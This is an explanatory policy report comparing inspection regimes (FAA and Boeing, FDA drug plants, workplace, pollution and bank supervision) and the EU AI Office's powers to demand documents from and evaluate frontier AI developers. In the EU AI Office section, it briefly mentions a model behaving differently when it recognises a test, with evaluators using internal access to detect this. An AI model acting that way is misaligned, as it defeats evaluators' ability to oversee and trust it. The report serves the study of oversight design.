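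The problem this time was how Boeing had built the aircraft. The FAA had been issuing the airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft itself since 2019, so delegation of the final approval can't explain the problem. (Claims Journal wrongly implies that Boeing lost the authority to issue them because of the 2024 accident.) An official is more likely to notice poor work by watching the assembly than by checking the finished aircraft, where a panel may hide it.

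The FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls this limit unprecedented. The FAA also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024 (Fortune, 2025). The limit was surely the stronger penalty, because Boeing needed to build and deliver more aircraft to repair its finances. It also gave Boeing a continuing reason to improve, because the FAA could decide when to lift it.

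The FAA has leverage over manufacturers because they need its permission to build and deliver aircraft. Anthropic has proposed FAA-style testing of AI, but an agency that only tested models would not have that leverage.

The FAA has since relaxed its restrictions in stages. In May 2025, it renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. That October, it raised the production limit (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). In May 2026, it let Boeing raise production to 47 aircraft a month. Boeing hopes to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

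The FAA was more cautious about returning the final approval to Boeing. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. Boeing had lost this authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production quality problems. After eight months of data showed comparable quality findings in both sets of weeks, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

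Alternating weeks between FAA and Boeing staff was a clever way to test whether Boeing's were more lenient, and more regulators should try something like it. The similar findings are encouraging, but they are limited evidence because Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two groups, which gave its staff good reason to be careful. The comparison also can't reveal a defect that both groups would miss, and the door plug showed that this can happen.

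The FAA says the change will let its inspectors spend more time on risks earlier in the manufacturing process. That is a good reason to delegate the final check, provided the inspectors go to the factory floor. The agency has promised to continue its inspections and audits there, including of critical assembly work.

Boeing is preparing another 737 production line. It cleared an important regulatory step in November 2026, but must still complete an FAA audit before it can start deliveries from the line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). The FAA can hold up those deliveries if it finds a problem. Whether it finds one will depend on how much of the audit its inspectors spend watching people build aircraft rather than reading Boeing's account of how it builds them.

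## What happens when a drug regulator inspects a factory?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories for a few days at a time, often years apart, and has no resident inspectors like the NRC's. Its staff spend much of each visit checking records. Nobody can tell by looking at a tablet whether it contains the right dose or will still work in two years, so patients and officials rely on the manufacturer's own tests. The FDA has long dealt with companies that faked their test results. AI developers also test their own products and report the results.

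### The right to enter

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets FDA officials enter any factory or warehouse that makes, packs or stores drugs for sale across state lines. According to Justia's *§374. Inspection* (2018), they must show their credentials, give the person in charge a written notice, and inspect at reasonable times and within reasonable limits. They can hand over the notice when they arrive, so it need not give the company time to prepare.

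In 2012, Congress added a penalty for obstructing inspections. According to FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device*, a drug now counts as "adulterated" if the plant that made it delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses to let inspectors in. The term otherwise covers contaminated or badly made products. Adulterated drugs are illegal to sell, so the company can't legally sell drugs from that plant, and the FDA doesn't have to prove that anything is wrong with them.

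The rule matters most abroad, where American officials can't simply insist on entering. The FDA doesn't even issue its usual notice of inspection in other countries, according to Sweeney (2025), in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates*, a presentation by a deputy director of the inspectorate. A foreign manufacturer can turn inspectors away, but it risks losing the American market. The FDA also expects companies to send records when it asks for them. It has sent warning letters to two Chinese makers of active ingredients that refused, according to RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight*. (RAPS is a professional society for people who work in regulation.)

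### Why the inspectors come

Before the FDA approves a new drug, it may send inspectors to the factory for a pre-approval inspection. They check that the data in the company's application are accurate and authentic, and that the factory can make the drug properly. The FDA can skip the visit if the factory has already passed an inspection for a similar or more complex product (GAO, *Drug Safety*, 2024).

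After approval, the FDA makes routine visits called surveillance inspections. These cover the systems the factory uses for all its products, such as its laboratories, equipment, raw materials and labelling. A for-cause inspection follows up a specific concern, which may come from a patient's complaint, an earlier violation or the manufacturer's own report of a problem. In December 2022, for example, the FDA began investigating contaminated eye drops that had caused infections, blindness and deaths. Its inspectors found that the factory had not followed its procedures for keeping microbes out.

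The FDA decides which factories get a routine inspection, and manufacturers have no say. It scores each factory on its type and history, the products it makes and the time since its last inspection. Factories that the FDA has never inspected, or has not inspected for five years, go to the top of the list whatever their score. When it planned for fiscal year 2020, the FDA had about 4,200 factories to choose from but only enough staff for 1,500 routine inspections, GAO reported in 2022. It assigned 450 of those inspections to the overdue factories and 1,050 to the ones with the highest scores.

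### From the front door to the border

Inspectors usually arrive during working hours and ask for the most senior person responsible for the site (Eglovitch, *FDA official*, 2026). They present their credentials and, in the United States, a notice of inspection, Form 482. They then watch production, review procedures and records, and meet managers at the end of each day to discuss what they found.

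Suppose a batch of tablets has a certificate showing that it passed its test for the correct dose. An inspector can ask for the raw data, the original readings from the laboratory instrument. She can also ask for the audit trail, a log where the instrument's software automatically records who created, changed or deleted each result and when. The trail might show that an analyst tested the batch at nine o'clock, got a failing result, deleted it, and tested again at eleven. The second reading could be genuine, but the certificate would still be misleading because it left out the failing result.

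An official who read only the certificate would have no reason to doubt it. The inspector's check can also fail, because somebody may have switched the log off or run the test on a different sample. But she can compare the log with other evidence, such as the instrument's record of use, the analyst's attendance and the number of samples left in the storeroom. Making all of these agree takes much more work than forging one document.

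A visit typically lasts three to seven days, according to RAPS. If the inspectors see anything they think may break the law, they list it on a Form 483 and give the form to the managers. RAPS reviewed 50 of these forms from India and found that most of the observations concerned fairly ordinary lapses in paperwork or procedure, but others were startling. Staff had altered official documents in front of an inspector and recorded important manufacturing data in pencil on scraps of paper.

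Form 483 is a list of observations and not a final decision. The FDA reviews the findings and puts the inspection in one of three classes:

- "No action indicated" means that the inspectors found nothing significant.
- "Voluntary action indicated" means that they found deficiencies, but the FDA leaves the company to correct them.
- "Official action indicated" means that the deficiencies are serious enough for the FDA to act.

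The FDA put about 13% of inspections in fiscal year 2019 in the most serious class. After such an inspection, it may send a warning letter in which it lists the violations and tells the company to correct them. It can also put a foreign factory on "import alert", which lets border officials hold the factory's products without first examining each shipment. An import alert can cost a company far more than a fine, because it stops sales until the FDA is satisfied.

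### What Ranbaxy's reports left out

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug company and a major supplier of generic medicines, the cheaper copies of brand-name drugs, to the United States. Manufacturers have to test stored samples at set intervals to show that a drug lasts until its expiry date. Ranbaxy's annual reports to the FDA gave the wrong dates for some of these tests, which its staff had carried out weeks or months later than reported. Staff had also done some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart.

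In 2005, Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, told the FDA that the company was inventing data, although its reports looked orderly. Inspectors who visited one of its Indian factories the next year found incomplete test records and an inadequate programme for checking how long drugs would last. In May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal penalties and civil settlements. The plea came eight years after Thakur's warning, even though the authorities had an insider to tell them where to look.

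The forgery continued after the conviction. The FDA planned a surprise visit to a Ranbaxy plant in northern India for a Monday in January 2014, according to Eban (2019), a journalist whose book on generic drugs draws on about 20,000 internal FDA documents. The official in charge feared that somebody had leaked the date, so he booked the flights outside the FDA's travel system and sent two inspectors on Sunday morning instead.

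The inspectors went straight to the quality control laboratory, where dozens of employees were getting ready for Monday. Workers were backdating laboratory analyses and records of training and cleaning. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. If the inspectors had come on Monday, they might well have found a complete set of records. They also found vials at the back of drawers and a sample room full of flies. The FDA sent a warning letter and blocked the plant's drugs from the United States.

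### Weeks of notice, or none

FDA inspectors have generally arrived unannounced at American factories, while foreign factories have had up to 12 weeks' notice, as a GAO official told Congress in testimony reported by RAPS. The law didn't require advance notice, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, but the FDA gave it partly for practical reasons. Its staff needed visas, transport and translators, and a wasted trip to India costs far more than one to New Jersey. Notice also meant that the right people and records would be there.

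The arrangement gave companies time to prepare. One inspector told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." Altaf Lal, who took over the FDA's India office in 2013, learned that some plants had told employees in writing to create false records before an inspection. Eban reports that companies also booked inspectors' travel and took them on golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal, and that hotel staff passed on the inspectors' itineraries.

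Lal persuaded the FDA to run a pilot in which it gave short notice or none for all its inspections in India, and the Ranbaxy visit was the first without warning. At another plant, the inspectors found perfect paperwork for sterility tests on the air, water and surfaces, but the samples didn't exist. Eban reports that the share of inspections ending in "official action indicated" rose by almost 60% under the pilot.

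That is the best available figure for the effect of surprise, but the FDA may also have visited worse plants during the pilot or sent tougher inspectors. The choice of plants can make a large difference. In fiscal year 2021, when the pandemic stopped most routine visits, the proportion of all FDA drug inspections in the most serious class rose to 30%, probably because more of them were responses to known problems. A before-and-after comparison is also weaker evidence than the randomised studies of inspection done in other industries. The forged records are more persuasive than the percentage, because the inspectors probably wouldn't have caught people writing them if the plants had had several weeks' notice.

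The FDA ended the pilot in July 2015 and later returned to giving notice for routine inspections in India. It told a journalist only that it had decided to stop after an evaluation. Eban suggests that the agency was under political pressure to approve more low-cost medicines. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the pressure was why the pilot ended.

A second pilot, in India and China, began in March 2022 with a much better design. The FDA plans to compare about 250 inspections announced at least eight weeks ahead with about 250 announced 72 hours ahead or less, sometimes less than an hour. It will compare the violations found and the costs. A few of the early visits ran into problems that the old system was meant to prevent. One factory had gone out of business, another said it wasn't ready, and two others already had inspectors from another country on site. The FDA sent the inspectors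 from the first two to other factories the next day.

The pilot has progressed slowly, from about 61% complete in October 2025 to 62% the following March. The FDA was still evaluating it in October 2025 and has not yet published a comparison of the findings from the two kinds of visit.

On 6 May 2025, without waiting for the results, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections abroad and clarify its policies so that inspectors refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. It said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign plants had advance notice. This suggests that foreign plants need more attention, but it can't show how much more the FDA would find through unannounced inspections. AAM (2026), the trade association for American generic manufacturers, replied that some calls for unannounced foreign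 inspections rest on misunderstandings about the quality of generic drugs.

Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that unannounced visits rose from 47% of the FDA India office's inspections in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of fiscal year 2026. In China, the share rose from 19% to 61%. The number of surprise visits in India barely changed, from about 65 out of 139 inspections in 2025 to about 66 out of 76 in the unfinished year. India's share rose because the office made far fewer announced visits. In China, the number of surprise visits nearly doubled, from about 36 to about 70.

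### Too few people to go

Surprise visits take more staff. For safety, the FDA sends two inspectors on each unannounced visit in the pilot, whereas most foreign inspections used to need only one. It was already struggling to cover the factories on its list. GAO's figures show how far inspections fell during the pandemic and how slowly they recovered:

| Fiscal year | Inspections abroad | Inspections in the US | Total |
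|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 977 | 694 | 1,671 |
| 2020 | 374 | 376 | 750 |
| 2021 | 59 | 306 | 365 |
| 2022 | 276 | 487 | 763 |
| 2023 | 621 | 444 | 1,065 |

The 2023 total was 36% below the 2019 total. The FDA had 4,743 factories to cover in January 2024, so at the 2023 rate it could make about one visit for every four or five factories each year. Routine and for-cause inspections rose again in 2024 but remained well below pre-pandemic levels, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

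The missed visits left more factories that the FDA had never inspected or had not visited for five years. Because the FDA inspects these first, its inspectors have less time for the most dangerous sites. The FDA planned shorter inspections of some low-risk factories in 2024 to help clear the backlog. It also accepts reports from European regulators in place of some of its own visits, and did so almost 200 times in 2023. This is a sensible way to avoid inspecting the same factory twice, provided the other regulator inspected it properly. A report from a regulator outside that arrangement was once only three pages long, too short to be useful.

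Vacancies among FDA drug inspectors rose from 25 in November 2021 to 73 in 2023, then fell to 51 by June 2024, according to GAO figures reported by RAPS. At that point, four of the seven inspector posts in the agency's India office and seven of the nine in China were empty. Between October 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 people into its main group of inspectors and lost 105. Most of those who left moved to other jobs within the agency, often for the same pay and less travel. One inspector spent 41 hours getting to an inspection in China, and another told GAO about being assaulted on a foreign trip.

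Hiring new inspectors doesn't quickly replace the experience of those who left. By May 2024, about 63% of the inspectors had joined within the previous five years, and the senior staff who trained them had less time for their own inspections. The FDA had just over 200 drug inspectors in March 2026 and hoped to add about 45 over the next year or so. New inspectors typically need two or three years before they can inspect a foreign factory alone, so most of these recruits won't be ready until 2028 at the earliest.

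## Does inspection make firms safer, and when does it fail?

Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which makes it hard to tell whether their visits help. A factory that has just had a serious accident is likely to attract an inspector, but it is also likely to have fewer accidents the next year, because bad years are usually followed by more ordinary ones. Anyone who compares the two years will credit the inspector with an improvement that would have happened anyway. Comparing inspected factories with all the others makes inspections look less effective than they are, because the inspected factories were more dangerous to begin with.

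The best studies avoid this by using visits that don't depend on how dangerous a firm is. They cover ordinary workplaces, polluting factories and banks, not reactors, aircraft or medicines. They also suggest that inspection may work by deterring firms that fear getting caught, finding problems that somebody then has to fix, or giving managers useful advice.

### Workplaces chosen by lottery

From 1996 to 2006, Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones in the same industries and regions. Inspection reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. Levine (2012) told a congressional hearing that the decline lasted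 at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers counted insurance claims because they didn't trust the firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make a firm keep fuller records, so its logs can show more injuries after a visit even if the workplace has become safer. Any regulator that judges its success by the number of incidents companies report has the same problem.

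The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt the firms' sales, payroll or survival. The sales estimate was imprecise, though, and was consistent with anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 9%.

A Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence of cause and effect only "moderate", even though the study's title includes the word "randomized". The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the agency's draw, so they built the comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over whether to visit a selected firm. The study was therefore not a true experiment, but its result is credible because the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

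The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did use a lottery, with 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, reports a much smaller effect. Serious injuries fell by about 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, measured over the year of the visit and the next three. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

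*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that the same programme reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 per inspection. The gap between this estimate and the 4% figure is probably due partly to the comparison group. Inspectors visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery within the next three years, which would make the benefit look smaller unless the researchers adjusted for it. The 4% figure deserves more weight because the researchers committed in advance to the analysis that produced it. An inspection costs about $3,400, so even the smaller effect looks like good value.

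Levine suggests that firms fixed the violations inspectors found, learned from what the inspectors told them, or became more alert to danger after the visit. His data can't be used to tell these explanations apart. They also can't be used to estimate how many firms behaved better because they feared a visit, since firms in the comparison group had the same fear. The total effect of having an inspectorate may therefore be larger than the effect of one inspection.

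### Auditors paid by the polluter

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. An auditor could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

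*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state regulator on 473 plants. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers then did "backchecks", unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

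Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit. Backchecks found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives and not just from better auditors.

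The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

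Deterrence therefore influenced both the auditors, who reported truthfully because somebody might check their work, and the plants, which cleaned up when a truthful report could lead to a penalty. Accurate reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anybody.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

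AI developers also choose the outsiders who examine their models. A research group with a reputation to protect may well be more honest than an auditor selling cheap reports to textile plants. But Gujarat's existing system of certification, rotation and threatened punishment did not keep auditors honest while the plants were paying them.

### Who decides where to go

The same researchers also doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants in Gujarat and assigned the extra visits at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally focused on the plants it expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half the plants got less than one. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's targeted ones.

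The researchers used a model based on the experiment to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Much of the value of inspection in Gujarat therefore came from finding the worst plants, which the regulator could do because it had a rough idea of where they were. But the researchers judged its information about pollution to be poor, and thought better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

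One likely reason random visits worked better in California than in Gujarat is that workplace injuries cost the employer money, so a firm that learns about a hazard has its own reason to fix it. A plant that dumps dirty water saves money, and in Gujarat it could expect mild treatment unless the violation was extreme. Advice may be enough when safety also benefits the company, but inspections need to be backed by penalties when other people bear most of the harm.

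### More hours from bank supervisors

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, spend more time on large and risky banks, so simply comparing banks that get more supervision with those that get less would again mislead. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016, revised 2019) uses a method that avoids this problem.

The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts whose boundaries have hardly changed since Congress passed the law creating them in 1913. Supervisors in each district give extra attention to its biggest banks. In 2014, a bank with $20 billion in assets would have stood out in the St Louis district, where the largest had $26 billion, but not in New York, where the largest had $2.6 trillion. The researchers compared banks at the top of their districts with similar banks elsewhere that ranked lower. Supervisors spent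 about twice as many hours on the top banks.

Between 1991 and 2014, the more closely supervised banks had 15% to 25% fewer bad loans as a share of their lending. Their earnings were also less volatile, and the advantage was largest when the industry was in trouble. They didn't grow more slowly or make lower profits. A 20% increase in supervisory hours is associated with an estimated 9% to 10% fall in earnings volatility.

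This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because the biggest banks in a district may differ from their matches in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as how much competition they face. Some of the results, especially those based on share prices, were not statistically significant. All three authors worked for the New York Fed, one of the supervisors they were assessing.

The study can't show how the supervisors helped. They may have strengthened a bank's own risk managers in arguments with colleagues who wanted quick profits. They may also have passed on good practices they had seen at other banks, which few outsiders could do.

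### When examiners defer to the bank

Regulatory capture happens when an authority that should protect the public starts to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because an examiner who works inside a bank may want to get on with the people she sees every day.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why the bank had failed to see it coming. Beim and a team of the bank's senior staff interviewed dozens of employees. According to ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, they found that examiners feared contradicting their bosses and that managers watered down findings until everybody could agree on them. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to take the remark out of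 his report, but he refused.

The New York Fed then stationed more specialists inside the largest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of compliance experience, who joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. Worried by what she saw, she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, Goldman emailed the team about a deal that would help Santander, a Spanish bank, meet a requirement to hold more capital. The deal closed that Sunday. The team's leader called it "legal but shady". But after a meeting with Goldman, one examiner worried that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, although the law already required it to answer. The team discussed sending a letter that would express concern without requiring Goldman to do anything.

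Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no proper policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss spent 40 minutes trying to change her mind, and the New York Fed fired her the following week, after seven months in the job. The New York Fed says it fired her purely because of her performance. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whether her claims were true. Dudley told senators that senior supervisors believed Goldman did have a policy, according to Truthout's *High-Level Fed Committee Overruled Carmen Segarra's Finding on Goldman*. Beim told the same hearing that the recordings illustrated the problems he had found in 2009. The Federal Reserve announced a review of whether it was too close to the banks, according to Fortune's *Stung by criticism, Fed will review how it supervises large banks* (2014).

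One examiner's recordings of one team can't show how common such deference was, though they are more persuasive alongside Beim's interviews, which covered far more people. The recordings also don't contradict the finding that supervision reduces risk, because that finding is based on medium-sized and fairly large banks and the worst complaints concern the largest. Hirtle and colleagues had to leave out the very largest banks because there were no similar banks to compare them with. The biggest closely supervised bank in their matched sample had just under $100 billion in assets.

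Like the NRC, the New York Fed tries to move its examiners every few years, but rotation doesn't stop managers from softening the examiners' findings. Beim recommended hiring people willing to disagree and rewarding them for it. The New York Fed says it adopted his recommendations, but Segarra's experience suggests that rewarding such people was harder than hiring them.

### Missing experts, old checklists and advance warning

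An independent inspector can still miss a danger she doesn't understand, as happened at Davis-Besse. The leader of the team at Goldman had spent years at the New York Fed but had never worked as an examiner. Time records can't show this weakness, and Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure supervisors' hours but not the quality of their work.

Checklists make inspections more consistent, but they usually cover dangers that somebody has already identified. For many years, US bank examiners mainly reviewed the quality of a bank's loans on a single date, typically once a year. In the 1990s, they began paying more attention to how banks managed risk, because new financial products were appearing too quickly for the old method. The change was sensible, but it didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Beim found that officials had noticed the growing risks and given long presentations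 about them, but none of the meetings ended with a decision to act.

Past harm can be a misleading guide to where inspectors should go next. An essay for the Center for Progressive Reform argues that when OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, chooses workplaces by injury rate alone, it visits many firms that are obeying the law and misses firms that under-report injuries or have dangers that haven't yet seriously hurt anyone. But Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented nearly twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries. The two claims are compatible, because counting injuries captures little of the benefit of removing a danger that has never injured anybody.

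Advance warning gives a company time to hide problems, as it did at Ranbaxy, which forged records. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits beforehand, so a plant could turn on its pollution controls for the day. But auditors still arranged their visits under the new system, and false readings fell by 80%. The warnings therefore probably explain only a small part of the false reporting, and surprise visits are of limited use if auditors have a reason to overlook problems.

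### When there are no disasters to count

These studies all measured things that happen often, such as injuries, pollution and bad loans. Hirtle and colleagues measured risk instead of bank failures because there were too few failures to study. A study of whether inspection prevents nuclear meltdowns or AI catastrophes would have even fewer cases to count.

Suppose an industry has ten companies, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and inspection would halve that chance. The probability of a decade with no catastrophe would be about 37% without inspectors (0.99^100) and about 61% with them (0.995^100). A quiet decade would therefore be only weak evidence that inspection worked. The federal workplace lottery included more than 13,000 workplaces and still left some doubt about the effect of inspection.

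Researchers can count warning signs instead, as the bank study did. This works reasonably well for banks because bad loans often cause them to fail. It is riskier where nobody knows which small problems lead to a disaster. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the performance indicators were all green while acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

The backcheck is the method that carries over best to frontier AI. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the same pollution again and compare the results, without waiting for a disaster. Officials could do the same with a developer's safety tests if they had access to the same model and enough detail to repeat them. They would learn whether the developer had reported its results honestly, though not whether it had tested for the right dangers.

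Deterrence is harder to apply to frontier AI. A company whose mistakes would mostly hurt other people is more like a polluter in Gujarat than an employer in California, so it may not act on advice alone. A fine after a catastrophe would come too late, and the company might not survive to pay it. Penalties would have to apply to smaller, more frequent failures, such as a false report or a skipped test.

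Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, but so few companies train frontier models that an AI inspectorate could visit them all. Its inspectors would still have to decide what to examine inside each company, with far less experience than Gujarat's inspectors of where the worst problems tend to be.

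## Can the EU AI Office, or any other government, inspect an AI developer?

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from frontier AI developers, test their models with access to their internals, and seek to have a dangerous model taken off the European market. It can't enter a laboratory to check whether staff follow the company's safety framework. Since August 2026, its officials have had the right to enter AI companies' offices in the EU, but only to check compliance with different duties. South Korea and China also let officials examine AI companies.

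The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The AI Act gives some powers to the office and others to the Commission as a whole. The powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, poses this risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

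### Asking for documents

*Article 91* of the Act lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state its purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn the developer about the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer must reply. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for any errors.

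An official can do more than read whatever a company chooses to send. If a company promises that "all internal use of our strongest model is logged and reviewed", an official could ask for every log entry from a particular morning in March, a date the company did not choose. But the company's staff would still find, copy and send the entries, and the official would have no independent way to tell whether some were missing.

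An official also has to know what to ask for. The FAA could have demanded Boeing's simulator results on MCAS at any time, but its officials didn't know about the worrying one. Article 91 doesn't let officials question an engineer directly, so they might never meet the person who could tell them what to request. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes, which may help if employees know about it and trust it.

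### Testing the model itself

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate a model. The office can do this to check whether a developer is complying with the Act, if the information the developer supplied under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office. In either case, the office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

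The second ground doesn't require the AI Office to suspect the developer of breaking the law, and the words "in particular" mean that it doesn't have to wait for an alert either. It could probably justify evaluating any of the most capable models. To check compliance with a rule unrelated to systemic risk, however, it must first ask for information and find the answer insufficient.

A second legal text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), spells out what access means. It came into force on 10 August 2026. Under its Article 2, the Commission can ask for:

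- the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves
- its source code
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is running
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission can't routinely demand all of this. It can set minimum standards for speed and capacity, so that a company can't grant access through a connection too slow to use. The developer must also remove technical obstacles that would materially impede the evaluation.

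Few of the outside groups that test models by agreement with developers could insist on this much access. A tester who can only type questions into a chatbot can't easily tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from separate filtering software. With the weights and internal access, an evaluator could test the model without its filters, or look for signs that it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

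The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise the company could read the evaluators' questions and adjust the model to do well on them. The request for access must state its purpose and a deadline, so the developer knows about the evaluation in advance, but with the logs off it may not find out which tests the officials are running.

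Turning off the logging would make theft harder to detect, because somebody who stole an evaluator's password could copy the weights without leaving the usual trace. The Commission would need to keep its own secure record. Unlogged access would also be useless for checking the promise about internal use. An evaluator with an employee's access could send the model a marked request and see whether a reviewer noticed it, but she would have to leave the logging on.

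The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It selects them through an open call, a standing list or a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn secure. The developer can object that an expert isn't qualified or independent.

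This avoids the problem in Gujarat, where auditors were unreliable because the plants they checked had hired them. Finding staff may be hard, though, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models have worked for developers or under contract to them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. Under the regulation, the Commission should take recent contracts into account, but it has some discretion because having had one does not disqualify anybody.

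### Fixes, recalls and fines

If the European Commission finds a problem, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. Under *Article 93* of the Act, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A request for withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this means the Commission needs an evaluation to ask for better safeguards, but not to ask a company to remove the model.

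A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. Christoph points out that the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This would often be quicker than a legal fight. The Commission can reopen a case if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information, but somebody has to find out first, so the commitments still need checking.

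The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. A developer might well challenge such an order in court, because the provisions of the AI Act that ask the Commission to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines do not mention interim measures.

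According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request properly, ignores a requested measure or denies access to a model. Secondary sources disagree about the fines. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for a company that refuses to provide information or access, but the law has no lower tier.

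The fine for refusing to cooperate is no lower than the fine for the violation a company might be concealing. If it were only a third as large, a company with something serious to hide would have a reason to refuse. The 3% rate applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and Christoph estimates that the fine would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent, Alphabet.

Even so, the FDA treats refusal more harshly, banning sales from any drug plant that refuses inspectors. An AI developer that denies access risks a fine, but only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings and given it at least 21 days to respond. The Commission could separately ask it to withdraw the model, but refusing access doesn't automatically make the model illegal to sell.

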